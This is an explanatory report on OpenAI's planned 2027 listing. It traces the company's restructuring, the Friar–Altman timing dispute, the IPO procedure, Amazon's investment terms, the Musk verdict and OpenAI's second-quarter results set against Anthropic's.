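# OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027, as its finance chief told staff in August 2026

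## OpenAI, its finance chief and how a company goes public

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, plans to sell its shares to the public for the first time in 2027. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told staff at an all-hands meeting on 19 August 2026 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. Two people familiar with her remarks described them to the broadcaster CNBC, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) relayed them. How firm the date is depends partly on who controls OpenAI and partly on the procedure for an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, which gives a company considerable freedom to change its plans.

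### What OpenAI sells

Most people know OpenAI through ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions use for free. Others pay for a subscription, and companies buy versions for their staff. Software developers pay to connect their own products to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), and programmers use Codex, a tool that writes code. When it announced a funding round in March, OpenAI (2026) said that ChatGPT's popularity with consumers brings its products into the workplace. Free users cost money to serve, and The Next Web lists that subsidy among the things that reduce OpenAI's margins.

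A private company does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders learn about OpenAI's sales from its own announcements and from figures that investors pass to reporters. Very often the figure is a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year.

Suppose a company took in $100 million last month and has been growing by 10% a month. Its run rate is twelve times $100 million, or $1.2 billion. Eleven months earlier it took in only about $35 million, so its revenue over the whole twelve months was about $750 million. The run rate and the annual revenue are both correct, but the run rate is 60% higher. If the growth continues, the company will take in about $2.35 billion over the next twelve months. If growth stops, it will take in $1.2 billion, and if customers start to leave, less. A run rate is a forecast that assumes the coming months will be like the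 last one.

### Who owns OpenAI, and who controls it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it finished rearranging the subsidiary's ownership. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this followed nearly a year of dialogue with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anyone who buys OpenAI shares in an IPO will own part of OpenAI Group.

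When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly took no shares in the new company, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted.

Those percentages are now out of date because OpenAI has since sold many new shares. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion of committed money at a "post money valuation" of $852 billion. A post-money valuation is the price per share in a funding round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Without the new money, the existing shares were worth $730 billion. The buyers of the new shares were to get 122/852 of the company, or about a seventh, so everyone else's stake would shrink by about a seventh. The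 Foundation's 26% would become about 22% and Microsoft's 27% about 23%, provided that OpenAI issued no other shares and neither holder bought or sold any.

Existing shareholders' stakes shrank gradually because some of the money came in instalments. According to a bubbles.town post on Microsoft's figures, the company still held about 27% of OpenAI at 31 March 2026 on an "as-converted" basis, which treats securities convertible into ordinary shares as already converted. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, paid the first of its three $10 billion instalments on 1 April and the last on 1 October. It has now put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owns about 13%, according to a Chinese report on its results, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). At the March share price, that stake would be worth around $110 billion.

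The $852 billion valuation is a limited guide to what the whole of OpenAI is worth, because it is based on the price a few large investors agreed for a part of the company. Two of the three largest also do business with OpenAI. Amazon, which agreed to invest $50 billion, rents out computing capacity, and Nvidia, which invested $30 billion, makes chips. The $122 billion raised did not all arrive at once. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. An IPO could therefore bring in a large sum from Amazon on top of what new shareholders pay.

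The Foundation has special voting rights that no other shareholder has, which let it appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board and replace directors at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole organisation. In its November update, Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, concluded that decisions on safety and security need the nonprofit's approval, and that the nonprofit could stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The campaign also noted that only the Foundation's board can hire the company's directors, but its right to fire them is "non-exclusive", so somebody else can remove them too.

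The Foundation can formally pick OpenAI Group's entire board with about a quarter of the stock, but the two boards are mostly the same people. Under the new structure, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. A second director was due to switch to the same arrangement within a year. With so many shared members, the Foundation's board seems unlikely to overrule the company's very often, and Not For Private Gain was surely right that how OpenAI uses the structure may matter more than the legal terms.

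Critics have also asked whether the nonprofit got enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. In reply, OpenAI pointed to the nonprofit's warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

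The Foundation's grants that year came to about $41 million. Taylor had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and protection against the risks of AI, but a foundation whose wealth consists of shares in one private company cannot easily turn that wealth into grants. Listing the company on a stock exchange would make this easier, so the Foundation has at least one reason to want a listing.

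### Sarah Friar and the rival

Friar has been through two public listings. She joined OpenAI as chief financial officer in June 2024, and she manages the company's budget, deals with its investors and prepares its books for a listing. Earlier in her career she was an analyst at the bank Goldman Sachs and a finance executive at the software company Salesforce.

From 2012 to 2018 she was chief financial officer of Square, the payments company Jack Dorsey co-founded, and took it through an ordinary IPO in November 2015. Private investors had valued Square at about $6 billion the year before, but the IPO valued it at about $2.9 billion.

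She then ran Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, and was its chief executive when it went public, as Gizmodo noted in its story on the August meeting. Nextdoor took a different route to the exchange, merging in November 2021 with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that lists and raises cash solely to buy a real business. The deal valued Nextdoor at about $4.3 billion, and by the time Friar left in 2024 the shares had lost more than two-thirds of their value. Much of the fall was due to market conditions, and most companies that listed through SPACs in 2021 did badly. Still, few finance chiefs have seen more closely how much a company's private valuation can differ from what public investors will pay.

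Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main rival. It was also preparing an IPO in August 2026, and it listed that November, before OpenAI.

### How a company goes public in the United States

A company that wants to go public first chooses banks to act as its underwriters. For a fee, they find buyers and usually buy the shares from the company themselves and resell them at once. One or two banks lead, and the rest help sell the shares. The banks also work with the company's lawyers and auditors on the registration statement, or Form S-1, which the company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it can offer shares to the public. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which goes to investors.

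For most of the SEC's history, the first version of that document became public as soon as a company filed it. In 2012 Congress allowed smaller companies to submit a draft confidentially, and in 2017 the SEC's staff extended the option to companies of any size. Almost all companies now use it, because they can learn what the SEC objects to while the draft is hidden from competitors, customers and staff.

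A confidential submission does not commit a company to going public. When Anthropic announced its own, it said the submission "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". It had not yet set a price or number of shares, and any offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors". The notice was only two short paragraphs because the SEC's Rule 135, under which Anthropic published it, allows little more. The law restricts what a company may say to promote its shares before it has filed publicly. If the company drops the plan before filing publicly, it never has to publish the draft. So the news that OpenAI had submitted a draft, in June 2026, showed that it had done a large amount of preparatory work and wanted the option to go public, but not that it would do so or when.

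SEC staff then read the draft, which usually takes about a month, and send back a letter of comments. They might ask how the company counts some of its revenue, or why it leaves out a risk. The company replies and submits an amended draft, and this repeats until the staff have no more questions. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether the shares are a good investment or sensibly priced.

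The accounts in the draft go out of date during this process. Under SEC rules, the latest figures can be no more than about four and a half months old when the offering goes ahead, so a company that waits must keep adding results for newer quarters. To list in spring 2027, OpenAI would have to include audited accounts for all of 2026.

During the review, the company may also meet large investors in private, which bankers call "testing the waters". Since 2019 the SEC has allowed companies of every size to do this, before or after they submit a draft. The company may explain its business and ask what the investors think, including what they might pay, but it may not take orders. If the big funds are lukewarm, the company finds out early, without the public needing to know, and may change its timetable.

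A company that has filed confidentially must publish its S-1, along with the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before its roadshow begins. The roadshow, a series of meetings at which managers and bankers market the shares, generally lasts a week or two. The public may therefore have as little as three or four weeks to study the company before being able to buy its shares.

A company can still cancel its offering after publishing its S-1. WeWork, the office-rental company, published its S-1 in August 2019. Investors disliked what they read, and WeWork withdrew the offering at the end of September.

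Around the start of the roadshow, the company adds to the prospectus a price range and the number of shares it plans to sell. The banks collect orders at prices in or near that range, and may raise or lower the range depending on demand. After the roadshow, the SEC's staff declare the registration statement effective, which makes the sale legal, and the company and its banks agree on a final price, normally on the evening before trading starts. In 2015, Square had to price its shares at $9, below its range of $11 to $13.

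The shares start trading on the exchange the next morning, and from then on buyers and sellers set the price. Square's shares closed their first day at just over $13. The company had already sold its shares at $9, so the gain went to the investors whose orders the banks had filled the night before. A big first-day rise suggests that the company sold too cheaply, even though it brings good press.

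Employees and early investors usually cannot sell their shares as soon as a company goes public. Before the IPO they sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period afterwards, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. The period is usually 180 days, though many companies now release the shares in stages. The lock-up is a contract with the banks, and no SEC rule sets its length. For staff, that length can matter as much as the listing date. If OpenAI listed in October 2027 with an ordinary lock-up, an engineer would have to wait until April 2028 to sell shares on the exchange.

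## From denying a listing to filing for one, October 2025 to July 2026

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day the company finished its restructuring, Altman called an IPO "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". Two days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) reported that OpenAI might file as soon as the second half of 2026, raise at least $60 billion and be valued at up to $1 trillion. The top valuation was twice the $500 billion at which investors had last bought its shares. At that valuation, raising $60 billion would mean selling about 6% of the company.

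Those figures came from three people whom Reuters did not name, who warned that the talks were early and everything could change. They also said that Friar had told associates the company was aiming for 2027, while some advisers expected late 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that an IPO was "not our focus" and that the company "could not possibly have set a date". The three people's estimate of the filing date, which can now be checked, was close. OpenAI had submitted its draft registration statement by early June 2026, slightly before the earliest date they gave.

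### "Not on the cards"

Friar responded within a week. "We're not getting ready for an IPO," she told the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference on 5 November, in remarks quoted by SFist, a San Francisco news site. She said a listing was "not on the cards right now" and that she did not want to get "wrapped around an IPO axle". According to Lamba (2025), in *OpenAI is not working on an IPO yet, CFO says*, she explained that OpenAI was putting growth and research ahead of profit, and said investors should not read the restructuring as a sign that a listing was near.

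Her denial is partly compatible with the Reuters report. A company that hopes to list in 2027 has no offering to prepare in November 2025, but it does have to build the accounting systems and controls that an offering will need. Friar described something close to that when she spoke of getting the company into a state to match its scale. By saying "right now", she also left open a listing in 2027. Her statement that "we're not getting ready" is harder to reconcile with three people's descriptions of preparations, unless she meant only that OpenAI had not yet put banks and lawyers to work on a registration statement.

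Altman sounded ambivalent about going public throughout the winter. At the start of November, he wished that his critics could short OpenAI's stock, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and said he "would love to see them get burned on that" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public*). By 18 December, he had told the Big Technology Podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that it might be "really annoying" for OpenAI to be public (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). He did not know whether a listing would come in 2026.

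In the same interview he gave two practical reasons for going public anyway. OpenAI needed a lot of capital, and it would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits". US law requires a company with more than $10 million of assets to start reporting to the SEC once any class of its shares has 2,000 registered holders, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Staff who received their shares as pay generally do not count. A company that reaches either threshold must publish much the same accounts as a listed one, even though this raises no money, and many then decide they may as well list.

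By January 2026 Friar had changed her tone too. "An IPO isn't off the table; it's a question of when," she told the Fox presenter Maria Bartiromo (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). She had also just published sales figures showing an annual run rate of more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion the year before. None of these on-the-record remarks included a date, and the only dates still came from unnamed people.

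### The $122 billion round

OpenAI could put off the decision because private investors were still willing to fund its growth. On 27 February 2026 it announced $110 billion in investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Smaller investors brought the total to $122 billion by 31 March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026).

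The extra $12 billion came from many investors. OpenAI thanked the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Thrive, the state-owned investors MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore, and managers of ordinary people's savings, including Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and funds affiliated with BlackRock. Microsoft also invested. More than $3 billion came from individuals who bought through their banks, which OpenAI had never allowed before. Big fund managers are the main buyers in most IPOs, and several now own OpenAI shares bought at the March price, so they will compare any IPO price with it.

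OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital", and much of it had not arrived when the company announced the total. Amazon was due to pay $15 billion on 31 March. SoftBank and Nvidia had each planned to pay in three instalments over the year, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. SoftBank's first $10 billion came on 1 April. If Nvidia paid on the same schedule and the smaller investors paid at once, OpenAI had about $47 billion of the new money in early April, less than two-fifths of the total. OpenAI has not published the actual amount. It also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

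Amazon's commitment to invest the other $35 billion depended partly on whether OpenAI went public. As a listed company, Amazon had to report the contract to the SEC, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) includes the terms. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, all at once or in parts. It would have to buy whatever was left if OpenAI either reached certain milestones or listed in the United States. Amazon redacted the definition of the milestones in the published copy. The listing could be an IPO or a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without an offering by underwriters. If neither event happened by the end of 2028 and Amazon had not chosen to buy, the commitment would lapse.

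The Information had reported in February that the milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. But Altman gave reason to doubt this when he told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, discussed his remark alongside the contract in its reading of the filings. It also found that the $35 billion commitment would end if the two companies ended their agreement to develop products together.

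Amazon's obligation to invest if OpenAI listed would have taken effect before the shares began to trade. Once OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, it could notify Amazon of the coming listing. Amazon would then have had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published its S-1, whichever was later. OpenAI could therefore have had the cash by the time it met investors on the roadshow. Amazon was to get 50,895,254 shares for its $35 billion, a fixed price of about $688 each, even if the market valued OpenAI at far more.

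Amazon paid without a listing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* summarised Amazon's SEC filing of 31 July, which showed that it invested $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon did not explain why. A listing cannot have forced the payment, because OpenAI had not published an S-1, so either the secret milestone required it or Amazon chose to pay. The split suggests that Amazon chose to make at least the first payment, since the milestone would normally have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares at once. But the contract allowed a partial purchase if the law permitted only some of it, so a regulator's timetable might also explain the split. OpenAI already has all of Amazon's $50 billion, so an IPO will not bring in any more under this contract.

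That removed one investment-related reason to hurry. But when OpenAI took Amazon's investment, it also agreed to spend $100 billion over eight years on Amazon's cloud services, on top of an existing $38 billion contract.

### Altman's date and Friar's doubts

On 5 April, five days after the round closed, The Information reported that Altman and Friar disagreed about when to list. Altman wanted an IPO as soon as the fourth quarter of 2026, while Friar had suggested to colleagues that the company might not be ready that year. The Information also reported that Altman had kept Friar out of some conversations with investors and some meetings on important financial decisions. PYMNTS summarized the report in *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*.

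The account of Friar's doubts, which Zitron reproduced in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, came from one person who had spoken to her. She had told colleagues that OpenAI still had too much "procedural and organizational work" to do and that its spending commitments were a risk. She was unsure whether it would need to spend so heavily on servers, or whether its revenue, which was growing more slowly, would cover the contracts.

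The Information also wrote that Friar had reported to Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, instead of to Altman since August 2025. Simo had just told staff she was taking medical leave. At most large companies the finance chief reports directly to the chief executive. Paul Kedrosky, an investor whom Zitron consulted, could not recall the finance chief of any major technology company objecting to its IPO plans before a listing. Such objections may well be more common than he thinks, because most never reach a reporter.

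A second report came on the night of 27 April, from Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal. Low (2026), in *OpenAI Is Missing Key Revenue, User Targets Affecting Plans For IPO*, reposted it on his blog. Jin's sources, again unnamed, said Friar had told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. They said she had also warned executives and directors that the company's internal controls fell short of what a public company needs. Some of the sources repeated that Altman wanted to move faster. Nobody outside can tell whether the two publications relied on the same people, so the second report only partly confirms the first. Friar's reported view had been consistent since October, when she was telling associates to expect a listing in 2027, before any of these arguments became public.

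Internal controls are the checks a company uses to make sure its accounts are right, such as rules on who may approve a payment, how to record a contract and who reviews the entry. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must each sign a statement every quarter vouching for its accounts and controls, so Friar would have to sign for OpenAI's. Knowingly signing a false statement is a crime.

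OpenAI's revenue and the size of its contracts explain her worry. OpenAI said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, calculated that OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone would cost $60 billion a year from 2027. If OpenAI's revenue doubled every year from its March level, it would bring in a little under $60 billion in 2027, and the Oracle contract would take all of it.

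Companies have to order this capacity before they know how much they will sell, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier in 2026 that if Anthropic bought computing power on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

Jin also reported that ChatGPT had missed its 2025 revenue target and an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of that year, and that OpenAI had then missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026 as Anthropic won programmers and business customers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February (Fortune, 2026) and was still approaching a billion at the end of July.

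The unnamed sources said less about Altman's reasoning, but there was a case for his position too. The Information reported that OpenAI would spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash. The March round was worth $122 billion, so OpenAI would need at least $78 billion more, and a large IPO was the obvious source. Friar made a version of this argument on the record in April, when she told the Associated Press that it was good to be able to tap the public markets because "they're much bigger than the private markets". She said OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue, but she would not give a date for a listing.

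Altman could also point out that buying too little computing power had caused problems. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was below forecast in 2025. A person who knew about the company's presentation to investors said demand had been higher than expected, so OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at the last minute, at higher prices. In April 2026 several AI companies, including Anthropic, had outages and were rationing use. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic's caution had turned out to be a failure to foresee demand.

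The risk of these commitments depended on whether OpenAI could reduce them, and outside observers disagreed about that. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, added up $1.15 trillion owed to seven suppliers and wrote that these obligations "do not flex downward" while revenue does. Gene Munster, a technology investor, said that OpenAI's computing contracts depend on its growth rate, according to Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*. If Munster is right, slower growth would bring smaller bills and Friar's worry would be much less serious. His firm owns a stake in OpenAI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. Rolfes relied largely on announced totals, which do not show what happens if OpenAI wants to buy less. Only the contracts could settle the question, and most of them are private. The size of the commitments is also uncertain, since Fortune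 put OpenAI's planned spending on compute at up to $600 billion by 2030, about half of Rolfes's total.

Rolfes concluded in late April that a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 was unrealistic and that mid- to late 2027 was more likely, because public investors would want several more quarters of good results first. He also thought that waiting would put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the first AI developer to list would set the standard by which investors valued the rest, and he expected Anthropic to be ready sooner. His forecast of the date is so far consistent with OpenAI's plan to list in 2027.

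### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI responded quickly to both reports. Altman and Friar told The Information they were "fully aligned" on the importance of computing capacity and had both taken part in every major decision about it for more than a year. After Jin's story, they issued another joint statement, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest they were divided or pulling back on new capacity. The next day, the company said there was "no truth" to talk of a rift over computing resources.

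The passages the press quoted from these denials are all about computing power. They don't address the date of a listing or Friar's view of the company's controls, the two points that mattered most to anyone hoping to buy shares in 2026. Rolfes treated the denial itself as evidence against the company, arguing that a healthy company has no need to announce that its leaders agree. That inference is hasty, because a company facing a damaging story in a major newspaper will usually respond whether or not the story is true. By his reasoning, no response could have helped OpenAI.

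Investors took the story seriously, and SoftBank fell 9.9% in Tokyo on 28 April. Oracle lost about 5% and CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, about 7%, Roytburg reported. Munster thought investors were over-analysing the story. He pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much it had missed by, or whether it had missed its actual forecasts or only its stretch targets, which a company deliberately sets high. The objection is fair, and Jin did not answer it in the report.

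Two days later, Friar came close to conceding the point in an interview. She said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) that she saw "a vertical wall of demand" for OpenAI's products and that "we feel like we're beating our plan at the highest level". But she said the business was young and hard to forecast on every measure, so she did not want to claim that "we hit on absolutely everything". OpenAI declined to provide revenue figures. The interview is the best on-the-record evidence about the missed targets, and it fits Jin's account quite well, since a company can beat its overall plan for the year and still miss a monthly revenue target.

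### The Musk verdict

While these stories were appearing, OpenAI was on trial in Oakland. Elon Musk, who helped found it in 2015 and left its board in 2018, had sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit and had unfairly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

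OpenAI would have found it very hard to sell shares to the public while that last demand was undecided, because IPO investors would be buying shares in OpenAI Group and Musk was asking a court to undo the arrangement that created them. A prospectus would have had to warn of this risk, and no underwriter could have told buyers what they would own if the court agreed. The damages he sought were also larger than the March funding round.

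On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject Musk's claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They found that he had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding OpenAI. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told AFP that the verdict "clears the path for an IPO" (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

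The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and a prospectus will probably have to mention any appeal still pending. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. A ruling that Musk sued too late is nearly as good for buyers of the shares as a ruling that he was wrong, but it does less to stop someone else, such as a state attorney general, from raising the same complaint about the nonprofit.

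### June 2026

Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June. A week later OpenAI announced its own in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The company had not decided when to go public and said it might be "a while", because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The submission gave it the option to go public sooner if that proved best.

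Most companies that announce a confidential submission use standard wording, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI's notice was just as short but gave reasons for delay, without specifying what would be easier to do while private. Announcing the draft also made it harder for OpenAI to drop the plan quietly. If the story was going to leak anyway, that drawback was small, and announcing it let OpenAI include its own warning about the date.

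Unnamed sources described an earlier listing than the notice suggested. They said OpenAI was working with the banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could come as soon as the autumn (Lipschultz, 2026). Altman reportedly told staff to expect one "within the next year", which would fit an IPO in October 2026 as well as one in the spring of 2027.

Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer doubted that OpenAI could take its time. In the Associated Press's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), he said it had filed at a "precarious moment" because it seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and that it had few other places to find the capital it needed. The March round is the best counterargument, at least for 2026, because OpenAI was still collecting instalments from investors who had already agreed to pay, and it did not need a listing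 to receive them.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was the third company in the queue and the furthest ahead. It also develops AI, and on its roadshow it had presented itself to investors as an AI-focused space company. It listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June, less than a month after Musk lost in court and before OpenAI went public. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026) had given that date four days earlier. Fortune's newsletter for finance chiefs described the offering as a $75 billion IPO, which was more than the $60 billion minimum that OpenAI had considered the previous October. The offering showed that public investors would put up that much for a single company, but it was less clear what this meant for OpenAI, since SpaceX also had rocket and satellite businesses.

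### Holding out for $1 trillion

On 26 June, less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that the company was weighing a listing as late as 2027, which could put its debut after Anthropic's. Dina (2026) collected this and related reports in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Altman had reportedly rejected the idea of an earlier listing at a lower price and wanted to wait for a $1 trillion valuation. CNBC reported that OpenAI had not yet set a date or held testing-the-waters meetings with investors.

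The $1 trillion is hard to interpret because, without those meetings, OpenAI had no direct evidence of what the big funds would pay. Any "lower price" that Altman rejected was presumably an estimate by bankers or advisers. The figure was also only 17% above the March valuation. If it included $60 billion of new money from the IPO, the existing shares would be worth $940 billion, about 10% more than in March. Altman may also have been thinking of Anthropic. Roytburg had noted in April that sales of Anthropic's shares between private investors already valued it at more than $1 trillion, while OpenAI's valuation was about $850 billion.

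If the report was right, Altman had moved towards Friar's date, though apparently for a different reason. She had reportedly doubted that the company would be ready in 2026, and he now reportedly doubted that investors would pay enough. Another year of work on its accounts could make OpenAI ready, but it might not secure a high enough price, which would also depend on the stock market and, if Anthropic went public first, on how Anthropic's shares performed.

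SoftBank's shares had their worst day in months, falling by as much as 13% on the news. Shares of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley slipped too. Many of SoftBank's investors had bet that OpenAI would list soon. Until it does, SoftBank has no market price for its stake and no easy way to sell it. A delay of a few months should not by itself reduce a large company's value by that much, so some of the sellers probably took the report as a sign that OpenAI could not get the price it wanted in 2026.

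## What Friar told staff on 19 August 2026

At an all-hands meeting on Wednesday 19 August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". Until then, nobody had quoted an OpenAI executive giving 2027 as the year of the listing. Altman had come closest in June, when he told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). His statement implied a listing by June 2027, while Friar's allowed until the end of December. She had already been pushing for 2027 in the spring, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*.

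Friar told staff that OpenAI might still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect". PYMNTS took the phrase from CNBC's story. Investors use "inflect" to describe a change in the pace of growth, and Friar evidently meant that growth should keep getting faster.

Friar played down the IPO, telling staff it was a milestone and "another fundraise" rather than a finish line. She said the $122 billion that OpenAI had raised in March "gives us flexibility". Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’* has her longest comment on Anthropic. She reminded staff that both companies had confidential filings with the SEC, and said there was a chance that Anthropic would make its filing public within weeks and "become public in September". She added, "That's OK, we are running our own race."

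September was a reasonable guess for Anthropic's listing. The company was already meeting investors, and if it had published its S-1 by the end of August, the 15-day wait and a short roadshow would have fitted into September. It listed in November, about two months later.

CNBC's account of Friar's comment rested on two people it did not name, so The Next Web was not strictly right that the comment put the 2027 timing "on the record". OpenAI did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked for comment. The quotations are still probably accurate, because the whole company heard them and colleagues could easily have contradicted a misquotation. CNBC also had good access to these meetings. According to Quartz (2026), it had reviewed a partial transcript of the previous all-hands, on 29 July.

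"Or sooner" left open a listing in 2026, but OpenAI would have had to act within weeks. Under the SEC's limit on the age of accounts, it could have used its June figures only until about 12 November, after which it would have needed third-quarter accounts too. It would also have had to publish its S-1 and complete a roadshow before the market went quiet for Christmas, and in late June it had not yet held its first testing-the-waters meeting.

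### A weak quarter and three departures

On 18 August, the day before Friar spoke, the Wall Street Journal reported bad news that OpenAI had given its investors about the second quarter. Revenue had risen 18%, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to Wheatley's summary of the story, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu put first-quarter growth at 35.7%, about twice as fast, in *OpenAI营收增速放缓亏损扩大，万亿估值面临压力测试* (2026).

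The operating loss grew by much more than revenue, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Operating costs, which equal revenue plus the operating loss, rose from $15 billion to $19 billion, or about four dollars for every extra dollar of sales. Most of OpenAI's spending goes on research. In the first quarter, by Huxiu's figures, OpenAI had $2.2 billion left after the direct costs of serving customers and spent $8.6 billion on research and development.

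Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Documents prepared for prospective investors put its preliminary second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Anthropic's S-1 later put the quarter at $11.6 billion (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). That figure fits the half-year total of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

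| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Growth from first to second quarter | 18% | about 145% |
| Operating result, second quarter | loss of $12.3 billion | small profit |
| Latest run rate at the time of the meeting | over $40 billion | $65 billion |

Two accounting differences make the comparison less exact than the table suggests. First, Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share, as You and Bye (2026) noted in *An update on AI's most important number*. That difference would have to account for more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue to erase its lead. Second, OpenAI's loss included the cost of paying staff in shares, which Anthropic had in the past left out of the adjusted figure it gave investors,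 according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). An outsider could therefore fairly have doubted Anthropic's profit in August. That doubt has mostly gone, because the S-1 also reported an operating profit for the quarter, the company's first.

CBINEWS wrote that some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed because they had expected the company to start closing the gap. OpenAI had told them that growth had picked up since it released new models in July. The Journal had no numbers to support this, but Friar included some in her slides a day later.

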